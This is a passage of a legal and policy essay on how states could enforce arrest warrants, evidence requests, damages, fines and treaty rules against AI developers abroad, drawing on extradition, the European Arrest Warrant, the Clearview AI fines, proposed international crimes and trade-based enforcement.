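Enforcing an arrest warrant, a regulator's fine or an award of damages requires another state's help once the person or the money is abroad. States are fairly willing to enforce each other's damages awards, less willing to hand over suspects, and rarely willing to collect foreign fines.

### Extradition

*Extradition* is the surrender of a suspect or convicted person from one state to another, usually under a treaty. A judge in the requested state checks that the request meets the treaty's conditions, and a minister normally makes the final decision. In the United States the secretary of state can refuse even after a judge has approved the request.

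States commonly refuse on these grounds:

- Nationality. China's extradition law forbids the surrender of Chinese citizens. The United States does extradite Americans, but its treaty with France does not oblige it to.
- Double criminality. The conduct must be a crime in both countries. Negligent manslaughter usually meets this test, which helps a prosecutor in Case 2. Training a banned system in Case 3 would fail it unless the home state had banned the system too.
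- Politics. Treaties exclude political offences such as treason, and many let a government refuse a request that it considers politically motivated.

A technology executive who travels abroad can still face extradition. On 1 December 2018, at the request of the United States, Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, at Vancouver airport. American prosecutors accused her of misleading a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. Her lawyers argued that the case was really about American sanctions that Canada did not share, but a Canadian judge ruled in 2020 that deceiving a bank is fraud in both countries.

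Days after Meng's arrest, China detained two Canadians. She never stood trial. In September 2021 a deal with American prosecutors let her fly home, and China freed the two Canadians just afterwards. Any government that arrested the head of a leading AI developer would have to expect pressure from the home state, though not necessarily the detention of its citizens.

### Evidence held abroad

Prosecutors who need evidence from another country use *mutual legal assistance* treaties. These usually let a government refuse a request that would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests.

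In April 2026, the United States refused to help France with its criminal investigation of X and Grok. In a letter seen by the Wall Street Journal and quoted in *Musk Snubs French Authorities* (Uren, 2026), the Justice Department called the requests "an effort to entangle the United States in a politically charged criminal proceeding" and relied on the First Amendment, the constitutional protection of free speech. The Paris prosecutor's office said it had no knowledge of the letter and stressed its independence, according to CP24's *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe* (2026).

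The American objection applies to only some of the nine suspected offences listed in *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026). Denying the Holocaust is lawful in the United States, but distributing child sexual abuse images is a serious crime there too. The investigation can continue despite the American refusal, but the French judges must rely on what police found in X's Paris office and on witnesses who choose to talk.

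Since August 2026, EU law has let prosecutors get around such refusals for some data. They can order many online services operating in the EU to hand over users' data, normally within ten days, wherever the company stores it. In Case 2, such an order might give prosecutors the attacker's conversations with the model, but it would not give them the managers' internal messages. An American company could also object that US law forbids it to give the contents of conversations directly to a foreign government.

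### The European Arrest Warrant

Under *mutual recognition*, states enforce each other's decisions without reopening them. EU members have done this with arrest warrants since 2004. A court in one country sends the warrant to a court in another, and ministers do not decide whether to surrender the suspect. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that German prosecutors could not issue these warrants, because justice ministers can give prosecutors instructions. German judges now issue them.

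For 32 categories of offence, the court that receives the warrant cannot check for double criminality if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least three years in the issuing state. The categories include murder, computer-related crime and crimes within the ICC's jurisdiction. A state can't refuse to surrender someone just because she is its citizen, although it may ask that she serve any sentence at home.

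Suppose a French judge issues a European Arrest Warrant for an American manager in Case 2, and she flies to Lisbon on holiday. Border police see an alert in a shared database and arrest her. A Portuguese court then has 60 days to decide whether to surrender her, with a possible extension of 30. It checks her identity, the paperwork and a short list of reasons for refusal, but not the strength of the evidence against her. Negligent manslaughter is not one of the 32 categories of offence, so the court may ask whether it is also a crime in Portugal, which it is. Neither American nor Chinese citizenship would protect her from surrender.

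The decision in Case 1 could be harder to enforce. If France based its jurisdiction on the death of a French aid worker in Kenya, the Portuguese court could refuse enforcement on the ground that Portugal would not have jurisdiction over the same offence committed abroad.

The warrant has no force in California. While the manager stays there, France has to make an ordinary extradition request, which the secretary of state can refuse. Uren thought Musk's lawyers should advise him to keep away from Paris. A European Arrest Warrant would extend that advice to all 27 EU countries, and probably to Britain, Norway and Iceland, which have similar arrangements with the EU. French prosecutors had not sought Musk's arrest when Straight Arrow News published *France escalates case against Elon Musk over X content and AI posts*.

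### A treaty on international crimes

The Ljubljana-The Hague Convention, which states adopted in May 2023, would improve cooperation between national prosecutors on genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. States can extend it to torture, enforced disappearance and aggression. It covers extradition and legal assistance, and a party that finds a suspect on its territory must extradite or prosecute them.

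The *Ljubljana - The Hague Convention* entry in the Dutch government's Treaty Database lists 40 signatories but only one ratification, by Latvia in August 2025, and no date of entry into force. The Netherlands has provisionally applied the part on legal assistance since February 2024. The United States, China, the United Kingdom and Kenya are not on the list.

Even if it were in force, the convention would help only in Case 1. It could let a Dutch prosecutor get company records from Germany or have an engineer arrested in Argentina. But France intends to keep its residence rule for prosecutions based on universal jurisdiction.

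### Damages

Courts enforce foreign damages awards more readily because the money goes to an injured person, not a foreign government. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention requires its parties to enforce one another's awards. Its parties are the EU (without Denmark), the United Kingdom, Ukraine, Uruguay, Albania, Montenegro and Andorra, according to the *Convention on the recognition and enforcement of foreign judgments* entry in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. China and Kenya have not signed. The United States signed on 2 March 2022 but has not ratified.

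The convention leaves out much of what people sue technology companies for. The law firm Stephens Scown lists defamation, privacy, intellectual property and certain competition claims among the exclusions. A person whom a chatbot falsely called a criminal could not use the convention. It also excludes fines and the activities of armed forces. The company in Case 1 might argue that the armed forces exclusion covers a supplier's work for an army.

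The convention covers claims over deaths, but the families in Case 2 might not meet one of its conditions. If they rely on the deaths to bring their judgment within the convention, the act that directly caused the deaths must have taken place in the country that gave the judgment. The families would argue that this act was the attack. The company would reply that the families sued it over the release, which took place in California. Both readings are plausible. The families could avoid the argument if the company had defended the case without contesting jurisdiction.

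#### What the American signature means for a claimant

The American signature, without ratification, gives a claimant no right to enforcement. The families would depend on the law of each US state, but most states have adopted a uniform act under which courts enforce foreign money judgments unless a recognised ground for refusal applies. The company could argue that the foreign court had no jurisdiction over it, that it did not get a fair hearing, or that the claimants won by fraud.

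After a helicopter crashed in China in 1994, Chinese companies sued the manufacturer, Robinson Helicopter, in California. Robinson persuaded the judge that China was the better place for the case and agreed to accept Chinese jurisdiction. A Chinese court later awarded the companies about $6.5 million, and in 2009 a federal judge in California enforced the award. The families in Case 2 might also be able to enforce a foreign award in the United States if an American judge sent their claim abroad on similar terms.

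Fraud can make a foreign judgment unenforceable. Villagers in Ecuador won a $9.5 billion judgment against the oil company Chevron over pollution. In 2014, a judge in New York found that their lawyers had used bribery and faked evidence, and barred them from enforcing the judgment in the United States.

### Fines

American courts generally refuse to collect foreign fines. The Supreme Court stated the principle in 1825, in a case about a slave ship. In 1892 it explained that the rule covers laws that punish a wrong against the public but not laws that compensate a private person. The uniform act on foreign judgments also excludes fines. A judge who collected a foreign fine would be using American public power to carry out another government's policy. British courts treat American fines the same way, so the rule does not reflect special hostility to European regulation.

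| Decision by a French court or the European Commission | In another EU country | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest warrant | Courts normally surrender the suspect within a few months | Extradition, which the secretary of state can refuse |
| Request for company records | Courts and prosecutors must normally help | Legal assistance, which the Justice Department can refuse |
| Damages for the families | Enforceable almost automatically | Usually enforceable under state law |
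| Commission fine under the AI Act | Enforceable against the company's assets | Not enforceable |

Collecting a fine can be slow even when the company has assets in Europe. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has imposed fines of about €4.5 billion but received barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A fine becomes payable only after a court confirms it. The large technology companies have valuable businesses in Ireland, so the regulator should eventually collect whatever fines survive in court.

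#### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, the American facial recognition company, has much less to lose in Europe. It collected billions of photographs from the internet without asking the people in them, and it sells searches of them, mainly to police forces. In 2022 Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million for breaking EU data protection law. France added €5.2 million when the company did not comply, and the Netherlands imposed €30.5 million in 2024, bringing the total to about €96 million.

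Clearview has paid none of these fines, according to the Austrian privacy group noyb, whose complaint TRT World's *Austria becomes latest battleground against Clearview AI* describes. The company has no establishment in the EU. It had also not appointed a representative there, as EU law required (Lupa.cz's *60 miliard tváří*). It did not contest the Dutch decision and so lost its right to appeal (TRT World's *Dutch watchdog levies fine on Clearview over 'illegal database' of faces*), which made the fine final but did not secure payment.

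Clearview contested a British fine of £7.5 million, imposed in May 2022. A tribunal ruled in its favour in 2023 because its customers were foreign law enforcement bodies. In October 2025 a higher tribunal held that British data protection law applies to the company, since its customers use the service to monitor people's behaviour. According to RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026), the higher tribunal did not decide whether the fine should stand. In December 2025 it gave Clearview permission to appeal to the Court of Appeal on jurisdiction (ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). Even if the regulator wins on every point, it will still have to find money belonging to Clearview that it can seize.

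European authorities and campaigners have therefore turned their attention to the people who run Clearview. The Dutch regulator said in 2024 that it would examine whether it could hold directors personally responsible, but does not appear to have penalised any of them. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its executives, which could lead to prison sentences.

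A prosecution would at least make European travel risky for the executives. But the Austrian data protection offence carries a maximum of one year in prison, which is just enough for a European Arrest Warrant but does not remove the double criminality check. An executive arrested in Spain could therefore argue that Spanish law does not treat the same conduct as a crime.

Regulators have had more success with Clearview's customers than with Clearview itself. In 2021 Sweden fined its own police 2.5 million kronor for using the service, and the Dutch regulator has warned Dutch organisations that they are not allowed to use it. Americans have also done better than Europeans, settling a privacy suit against Clearview in Illinois on terms that lawyers valued at more than $50 million, though the company did not admit liability.

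### American laws against foreign rulings

Some American politicians want to give companies broader protection from foreign rulings. Their model is the SPEECH Act of 2010, which stops American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that fall short of American free speech standards.

The federal GRANITE Act, introduced in the House of Representatives on 27 August 2026, would extend this to any foreign judgment, fine or order that enforces a "foreign censorship law". R Street Institute's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* (2026) says the definition includes laws that compel disclosures in ways that would chill expression. An American who received such an order could ask a court to declare it unenforceable, but could not claim damages.

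A rival bill, the HOMEFRONT Act, goes further. Cato Institute's *The GRANITE Act* reports that it would allow $25,000 in damages against the foreign government and forbid extraditing anyone for speech that the US Constitution protects.

Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. GRANITE had one House cosponsor in mid-November and will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, according to *America Has 46 Days to Draw the Line Against Foreign Censorship* (Ji, 2026), a newsletter that campaigns for the bill.

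Wyoming's House passed a state version by 46 votes to 12 in February 2026, but the full Senate never considered it (Wyoming Legislature, *Wyoming GRANITE Act*, 2026). A committee is now working on a narrower draft for 2027, the Wyoming Legislature's *Protected expression-limits on foreign judgments* (2026). It would forbid state officials to help with a foreign fine, extradition request or request for evidence if protected expression is a "substantial factor" in the case. The legislature's staff warn that one speech-related charge in a case might block help with all the others.

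Byrne (2026), the lawyer who designed the bill, argues in *America Strikes Back Against Foreign Censors With The Rulli GRANITE Act* that such laws are needed because even a threat that would be hard to enforce discourages people from speaking. This concern is reasonable for small American websites, which can receive orders from regulators in countries where they have no staff or property. But the bills would change little for fines, since American courts already refuse to collect them.

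They could matter more for damages and evidence. The developer in Case 2 might argue that publishing a model's weights is expression, because American appeals courts have treated computer code as speech in some cases. If a judge agreed, the Wyoming draft, though aimed at censorship, could prevent the families from enforcing a foreign judgment for the 400 deaths. A judge could allow enforcement by holding that the claim concerns a dangerous product, but the draft's wording does not make this certain.

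No American statute can protect a company's offices or bank accounts in Europe. The Cato Institute accepts this and suggests that some companies may close their foreign offices as a result. A developer that did so would be harder to fine, and its staff would be harder to arrest.

### Recognising safety certificates

Governments find it easier to recognise each other's safety tests than each other's punishments, because the company being tested usually wants the certificate. Under a mutual recognition agreement, each government names the laboratories it trusts, and the other accepts their results without repeating the tests. These laboratories can test against the importing country's rules. A 1998 agreement, for example, lets American laboratories check telecommunications equipment against European requirements.

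Article 39 of the EU's AI Act already lets testing bodies outside the EU assess AI systems if their country has an agreement with the EU. Under such an agreement, a laboratory in California could certify a system for sale in Germany without the United States having to adopt European rules. The Act currently requires outside certification for only a few high-risk systems and not for general-purpose models, so lawmakers would have to extend this requirement before it could affect the release in Case 2.

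The main danger is that a certificate from the least careful laboratory counts as much as one from the most careful. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly passing at any one laboratory. If the developer can try five laboratories whose mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. A developer that knows which laboratory is weakest needs only one attempt. Laboratories that depend on developers' fees also have a reason to be lenient.

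The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and sold them across Europe with a certificate from the German testing body TÜV Rheinland. The inspectors announced their visits in advance, and PIP hid the silicone from them. An AI developer could similarly show a laboratory a safer version of its model than the one it sells.

Government regulators can fail in the same way. European authorities relied heavily on American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, and the American regulator had delegated much of the work to Boeing's employees. After two crashes killed 346 people, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, Europe on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. European officials carried out their own review before letting it fly again.

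An agreement on AI would need a similar right to suspend recognition immediately. It should also require developers to have a model retested after a major update and to disclose every failed test, so that they cannot quietly try another laboratory. Members could limit recognition to tests that experts can repeat reliably. The countries that recognise each other's computer security certificates, including the United States, took roughly this approach in 2014, when they restricted automatic recognition mostly to basic evaluations and those based on jointly agreed standards. For more demanding evaluations, a company may have to pay for separate tests in each country.

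## Writing rules that reach developers in non-member states

Existing law covers Case 2 poorly and Case 3 hardly at all. Drafters could address this by adding a crime to the Rome Statute or writing a separate treaty on AI. The developer's home state might still not join, so some proposals would use trade restrictions against non-members and, as a last resort, force.

### Postericide and omnicide

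The most developed proposal for a new crime comes from political theory. In *Endangering Humanity*, McKinnon (2017) defines *postericide* as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". McKinnon considers humanity near extinction when a process is under way that would end the species if it continued. A person commits postericide by doing the kind of thing that starts or worsens such a process, even if disaster never follows.

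McKinnon compares the offence of postericide to drunk driving. A prosecutor doesn't have to show that a particular driver was about to kill somebody, only that she was over the alcohol limit, which lawmakers set using evidence about accidents. States or companies would usually be behind postericidal conduct, but only individuals would stand trial, as they do now at the ICC. McKinnon's two worked examples are about the climate, though she lists AI among the technologies that could go catastrophically wrong.

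The offence would depart from existing law by accepting recklessness, which article 30 of the Rome Statute generally does not, and by punishing the creation of a danger. McKinnon acknowledges that international criminal law has no precedent for crimes of endangerment, although they are common in national law.

A narrower proposal is a special convention on *omnicide*, the intentional destruction of humanity. Its supporters think neither genocide nor crimes against humanity fits. They have a point, since genocide requires singling out a protected group, which somebody who wants to kill everyone does not do, and crimes against humanity require a state or organisational policy, which a lone attacker lacks. But the offence would almost never cover a developer, because companies do not train models in order to kill everyone. And because no court would survive a completed omnicide, prosecutors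 could charge only attempts and preparation.

### Vagueness, causation and deterrence

The comparison with drunk driving is weakest on evidence, because lawmakers can study thousands of road accidents but nobody has statistics on human extinction. McKinnon borrows a test from the philosopher Henry Shue, who argues that people can act without a precise probability if the possible loss is massive, they understand how it would happen, the conditions for it are building up, and prevention is not too expensive. Climate change meets this test fairly well. AI meets it less well because experts disagree about how a catastrophe would happen, and McKinnon herself puts AI among the dangers with much less evidence or reliable theory behind them.

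A drafter could replace the vague standard with a number. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. That is a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk. Developers would know the limit in advance, but an engineer who slightly exceeded it in a harmless experiment would become an international criminal. It seems better to treat a breach as a licensing offence punishable by a fine.

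The great advantage of endangerment in Case 2 is that the prosecutor would not have to prove that the release caused the deaths. However, postericide would cover the managers only if the model could have helped somebody kill almost everyone, and 400 deaths fall far short of that. To cover Case 2, a drafter would have to set the threshold much lower, at a danger of mass death.

McKinnon concedes that the crime could do harm, because people engaged in dangerous work might go to great lengths to hide it, and a controversial new offence might make international criminal law more fragile. The second worry has grown since 2017 because seven states are leaving the ICC and the United States has sanctioned it. Applying the crime to AI raises another problem, because a person is reckless only if she knows about the risk. A company that never tests its model won't produce the evidence needed to convict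 its managers, so any such offence would need a separate duty to test.

### The ecocide proposal

Ecocide, the crime of severe environmental destruction, is much further along. Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa proposed adding it to the Rome Statute in September 2024, and the Democratic Republic of Congo later supported them (Killean, Lentz and colleagues, *Ecocide Question*, 2026). Vanuatu's proposal is before the Assembly's Working Group on Amendments (ICC Assembly of States Parties, 2024), but members have not adopted it (Kauffman, Haas and colleagues, 2026).

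The proposed definition covers unlawful or wanton acts by someone who knows that the acts are substantially likely to cause severe damage that is also widespread or long-term. A "substantial likelihood" is less than the near certainty that ICC judges usually require, but more than a bare risk. An AI version might make it a crime to release a model knowing that mass death is substantially likely to result. The managers in Case 2 could be guilty if the safety findings were that the model would probably help somebody carry out a massacre. They probably could not be guilty if the estimated chance was 2 per cent, although few regulators would accept a risk of that size.

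Some critics of the ecocide definition think it would still be too hard to prove what an executive knew, especially if she could point to tree planting or other measures as evidence that she expected no serious harm. An AI executive could point to safeguards in the same way. Other critics think the definition requires too little for a court whose convictions carry such stigma. Killean and colleagues also note questions about its breadth and vagueness.

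### Whether a new crime would cover Americans

Adding a crime requires the votes of two thirds of the ICC's members. Under article 121(5), the amendment then takes effect only for members that ratify it, one year after each does so. If a member has not accepted the amendment, the Court may not try its nationals for the new crime, or anyone for committing that crime on its territory. The article does not mention non-members.

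Members tried to settle the point at a conference in Kampala, Uganda, in 2010. They extended some war crimes involving weapons to civil wars, and recorded their understanding that the Court should treat non-members like members that had not accepted the change. They recorded the same understanding in 2017 when they added crimes involving biological weapons, blinding lasers and weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect.

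The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argued in *Why the New Weapons Amendments (Should) Apply to Non-States Parties* (Opinio Juris, 2018) that the understanding has no legal effect. The understanding appears only in the preamble to the amendments, and article 21 requires judges to apply the Statute first. For aggression, by contrast, members put the exclusion in the Statute.

Suppose Kenya has ratified a new AI crime and the United Kingdom has not. The table shows whom the Court could try if staff of one company committed the crime in Kenya.

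| Nationality | An existing war crime | The new crime, if the understanding holds | The new crime, if Heller is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| British | Yes | No | No |
| American | Yes | No | Yes |

The last column looks odd because a British engineer would escape trial while her American colleague would not. Heller replies that states that join the Court may reasonably get more control over amendments than states that stay out. His reading of the text is persuasive. Still, judges may use a preamble to interpret a treaty, and they would surely hesitate to convict an American of a crime when its drafters had said it would not apply to Americans.

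A drafter should therefore leave out the understanding and state in the amendment that the ordinary territorial rule applies. Members would probably resist. Costa Rica, Germany, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Vanuatu have proposed a similar change that would let the Court try non-members' nationals for aggression, according to a paper for the ICC Assembly of States Parties. The American Society of International Law describes members as divided over the proposal. Only 49 of the Court's 125 members had ratified the existing, narrower rules on aggression.

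Good wording would still not solve Case 3 if all the training took place in California. The drafter could define the crime as endangering people in other countries, so that part of it arguably happened wherever those people lived. The Myanmar decisions offer some support for this approach, but the Rohingya physically crossed into Bangladesh. A danger that nobody in Kenya has noticed is a much weaker link to Kenya, and accepting it would give the Court jurisdiction over every sufficiently dangerous training run in the world.

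### What an AI treaty could borrow from the ICC

Most proposals for enforcing an AI treaty use arms control as their model. In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, Pearce considers that model incomplete because private companies are likely to do most of the work a treaty would restrict. He recommends studying the International Criminal Court as the leading example of enforcing treaty obligations on people, not just states.

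Pearce would borrow complementarity and the Part 9 duties to cooperate from the Rome Statute. Those duties would help investigators when a company, its researchers and its data centre are in different countries. He also wants to close what he calls the "Lax AI Regulation Loophole", which lets a company break the rules in one country and profit from the results in another.

Pearce concedes that the ICC tries individuals, whereas an AI treaty would mainly have to control companies. He accepts that the crimes the ICC tries may reasonably seem far worse than training an oversized model, and that the Court is often criticized. He thinks states are unlikely to put AI development under an international criminal court, so he suggests penalties like those in the EU's AI Act. He also assumes that states have already overcome the political obstacles to a treaty.

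That assumption leaves out the hardest part of the problem, because Part 9 binds only members. If the United States stayed outside the treaty, copying Part 9 would not oblige it to hand over documents held in California. Complementarity is more useful here, because the United States would have a reason to regulate its own developers if a genuine investigation by any home state, member or not, ended the case abroad.

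### How a prosecute-or-extradite clause works

Treaties on hijacking, hostage-taking and torture require a country that finds a suspect on its territory to prosecute or extradite her. Suppose the United Kingdom has joined an AI treaty with such a clause and the United States has not. If an American engineer who led a banned training run flies to London, the United Kingdom must prosecute or extradite her.

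1. Before any of this happens, Britain has made the conduct a crime and given its courts jurisdiction over suspects who are in the country.
2. When the engineer arrives, police detain her or otherwise make sure she cannot leave, and they begin a preliminary inquiry.
3. Britain notifies the states with a claim to the case, including her home state.
4. If another state asks for her and the legal conditions are met, Britain may extradite her.
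5. If Britain does not extradite her, it must pass the case to its own prosecutors. They decide whether to charge her as they would for any other serious crime, and may drop the case if the evidence is weak.

The International Court of Justice enforced a clause of this kind in 2012. Belgium had sued Senegal for failing to act against Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad who was living in Senegal and whom victims accused of torture. The judges ordered Senegal to submit the case to its prosecutors without further delay if it did not extradite him. A special court in Senegal convicted Habré in 2016.

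The clause puts a duty on Britain but not on the United States, and American courts applied the same logic to a foreigner in *Yunis*. But taking hostages is a crime almost everywhere, while the engineer's training run may have been legal in California. If Britain's only link to the run were her arrival at Heathrow, many governments would regard a prosecution as unfair and as an intrusion on American sovereignty. The treaty would be easier to defend if it covered only people who were nationals of a member state, or who used computers or supplied the banned system in one.

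A convention on crimes against humanity may soon spread such clauses. Human Rights Watch (2025) lists the duty to extradite or prosecute among the points of expert consensus in the 2019 draft. According to Amnesty International, the current draft would cover any suspect within a state's reach, regardless of nationality or where the crime took place. The International Commission of Jurists (2026) expects states to work on the text over the next four years.

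The convention could help in Case 1 if the army's attacks amounted to crimes against humanity. To help in Cases 2 and 3, it would need a new offence. ABILA's *Environmental Destruction as a Crime Against Humanity* (2025), a proposal by a group of mostly American-based lawyers, offers a model because it would add environmental harm to this convention without changing the Rome Statute. Either home state could still refuse to join. Donat Cattin reports that the United States, then under President Biden, spoke in favour of starting negotiations, while China and Russia took a negative view.

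### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the best-known precedent for using trade against states that stay outside a treaty. Its members had to stop importing the main chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member could keep trading if the members found that it was following the rules.

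Every member of the United Nations has now joined. South Korea, which exported cars and electrical goods, joined in 1992, and many scholars give the trade limits part of the credit. But China and India joined only after members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes, so it is hard to say how much the trade limits achieved by themselves.

Two features of the Montreal Protocol make it an awkward model for AI. The United States and the main European producers were members almost from the start, so a country that stayed out risked losing access to most of the world market. Customs officers can also test a refrigerator for the banned chemicals. Members considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as some electronics, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. Goods designed with the help of a banned AI model would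 raise the same difficulty.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system that would rely on this kind of trade restriction. A new International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies. Inspectors would check whether a country had adopted the agreed rules and could enforce them, for instance by licensing large training runs and data centres. Certified countries would refuse imports that involved AI from uncertified ones, and could stop exporting advanced chips to them.

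Each government would inspect its own companies, so that a rival state could not learn their secrets through an international inspector. Smaller countries could ask the organisation to do the inspections for them. The proposal covers only civilian AI, so it does not address Case 1.

Under the proposal, a country would have to enact the trade restrictions to be certified. Governments are often reluctant to punish a treaty-breaker because each would rather let others bear the cost, but here a government that did nothing would lose its own access to the market. Trager and colleagues admit that this could also make the system brittle, since if one large market left, others might follow.

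Aviation already works somewhat like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other countries meet international safety standards, and can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if the country does not. The FAA puts pressure on the government, but the airlines suffer when it fails, so they have a strong reason to lobby for better regulation.

### Denying chips to outsiders

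*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a stricter proposal, published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everybody. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and put large groups of AI chips under international monitoring. Only members could own such chips or carry out supervised AI work. Sales of AI chips to non-members would be denied by default.

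A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to give up its large chip clusters or disable them permanently. These terms are much tougher than the Rome Statute's rules on withdrawal and would be a strong reason not to join. The draft also suggests that members might extend crimes against humanity to cover researchers' deliberate attempts to build superintelligence.

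The draft reserves five of the 15 seats on its executive council for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. It therefore seems designed for the United States and China to lead the coalition and put pressure on smaller states. Recent statements by the two countries make that hard to imagine. The United States has rejected centralised international control of AI, and in Shenzhen both governments stressed state consent, although in the context of the ICC.

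A coalition without them would have some power over the supply of chips. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, but a Taiwanese company manufactures most of them, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. But those machines contain American parts, so the United States could retaliate by cutting off the supply of those parts. An embargo would also leave a developer with all the chips it already had.

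### When economic pressure works

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, provides some of the best evidence that pressure can change outsiders' behaviour. In 2000 and 2001 it listed 23 countries and territories as uncooperative, which made banks wary of dealing with them. By 2006 it had removed them all after they improved their laws. Trager and colleagues report that 76 per cent of countries complied with FATF recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. These figures mostly measure whether countries have adopted the right rules, and Trager and colleagues accept that it is hard to tell how far money laundering has fallen.

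They also cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties with enforcement linked to trade and finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because a treaty can work well among its members without persuading other states to join.

Pressure has failed against China and the United States, the two countries that matter most here. In 2012 the EU began requiring foreign airlines to hold emissions permits for flights to and from Europe. China forbade its airlines to take part, and Congress passed a law that let the US government do the same. The EU suspended the rule for long-distance flights within a year, although its highest court had found the scheme lawful.

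Cutting off supplies can also fail if a country wants the technology badly enough. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main suppliers of nuclear technology began coordinating their export controls. India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but in 2008 the suppliers exempted it from their main restriction, largely because the United States wanted them to.

It is fairly clear that outsiders give in when they need the members' markets more than the members need theirs, and when they can afford to comply. A developer that earned most of its money in the United States and had its government's strong support would be well placed to hold out.

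### Trade law and sovereignty

A country shut out of the market could complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Trager and colleagues think the restrictions would probably survive, because trade law makes exceptions for protecting human life and essential security. Judges would ask how important the aim was, how much the measure contributed to it, how severely it restricted trade, and whether a milder alternative was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues note that lawyers still debate how far existing trade agreements cover AI.

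The closest precedent is a WTO dispute about shrimp. The United States banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the aim but ruled against the ban, because American officials had insisted on their own methods and treated some countries better than others. The Appellate Body approved a revised version in 2001, after the United States agreed to accept other methods that worked comparably well. An AI treaty should likewise certify countries whose different rules give equal protection.

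Even winning at the WTO may not help much. The Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States has blocked new appointments, so a state that loses a case can often prevent a final ruling by appealing.

The more serious objection concerns sovereignty, because a country that had no say in the rules would have to adopt them or lose its trade. The burden could fall on states with no dangerous developers. The superintelligence draft would require authorisation to sell non-members chips made with 28-nanometre or newer technology, including the processors in modern phones and laptops. If Kenya stayed outside the treaty, its people could lose access to everyday electronics because of a danger that arose in California. A fairer treaty would limit trade only in chips useful for large-scale training, and would share safe technology with poorer members.

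### Protective actions

If trade pressure failed, the superintelligence draft would let members take "protective actions" against any state or company trying to build superintelligence, even one outside the treaty. These could include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. A member could use them only as a last resort and in proportion to the threat, and would have to explain its purpose publicly and stop once the danger had passed.

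The draft relies on the right of self-defence in article 51 of the UN Charter, which arises when an armed attack occurs. Many governments also accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but a training run is not an attack, and nobody could say with confidence when a run would become dangerous. Members could promise not to treat each other's strikes as aggression, but they could not make that promise for a non-member, and under article 103 the Charter prevails over any conflicting treaty.

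*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, argues that a government that understood the threat would not want to build superintelligence, and that humanity's survival would justify limited military action against one that did. It cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. But Iran was a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many lawyers thought the strike illegal. Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, which left them knowing less about its programme.

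The argument for force is hard to dismiss if superintelligence really would kill everyone, but the states most likely to build it have nuclear weapons. Bombing an American or Chinese data centre could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty exists to prevent. Miotti avoids this danger by having members report suspected developers to the Security Council, although the United States and China can veto action there.

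### A set of clauses for Case 3

A treaty could put a good deal of pressure on the developer in Case 3 without using force or waiting for its home state to join. The table outlines how. "Banned training" means unlicensed training that uses more than a fixed amount of computing power.

| Clause | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Each party makes banned training a crime on its territory and for its nationals anywhere | Staff in a host state; a British engineer working in California, if Britain joins | Americans working in the United States |
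| Data centres must identify large customers, refuse banned training and keep records | Cloud companies with computers in a party | Data centres in the home state |
| No party allows the sale of a banned system, or of any model that the developer built from it | The company, through its foreign sales | A company that sells only at home |
| Parties license exports of AI chips and the machines that make them | Chip suppliers in parties and, through them, the developer | A developer that already has enough chips |
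| A party that finds a suspect must prosecute or extradite her, if the training had a link to any party | Staff who travel | Staff who stay at home |
| Parties protect employees who report banned training, and offer them asylum if necessary | Witnesses inside the company | Employees whom nobody has told about the training |
| A developer from a non-member may sell in parties if it accepts inspection and follows the rules | Companies that want to comply although their government has not joined | Companies whose government forbids them to accept inspectors |

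The last clause adapts the Montreal Protocol's exception for countries that follow its rules without joining. It would weaken the complaint that a company is suffering for its government's decision, and should make the trade limits easier to defend at the WTO. The treaty would give inspectors no right to enter the developer's American data centres, so they would need the developer's agreement.

The prosecution clause should give way to a genuine investigation in the home state, as under complementarity. The United States may well have no law against the training, and so nothing to investigate. The treaty should also accept, in place of an investigation, an American regulator's decision to stop the run and make the system safe.

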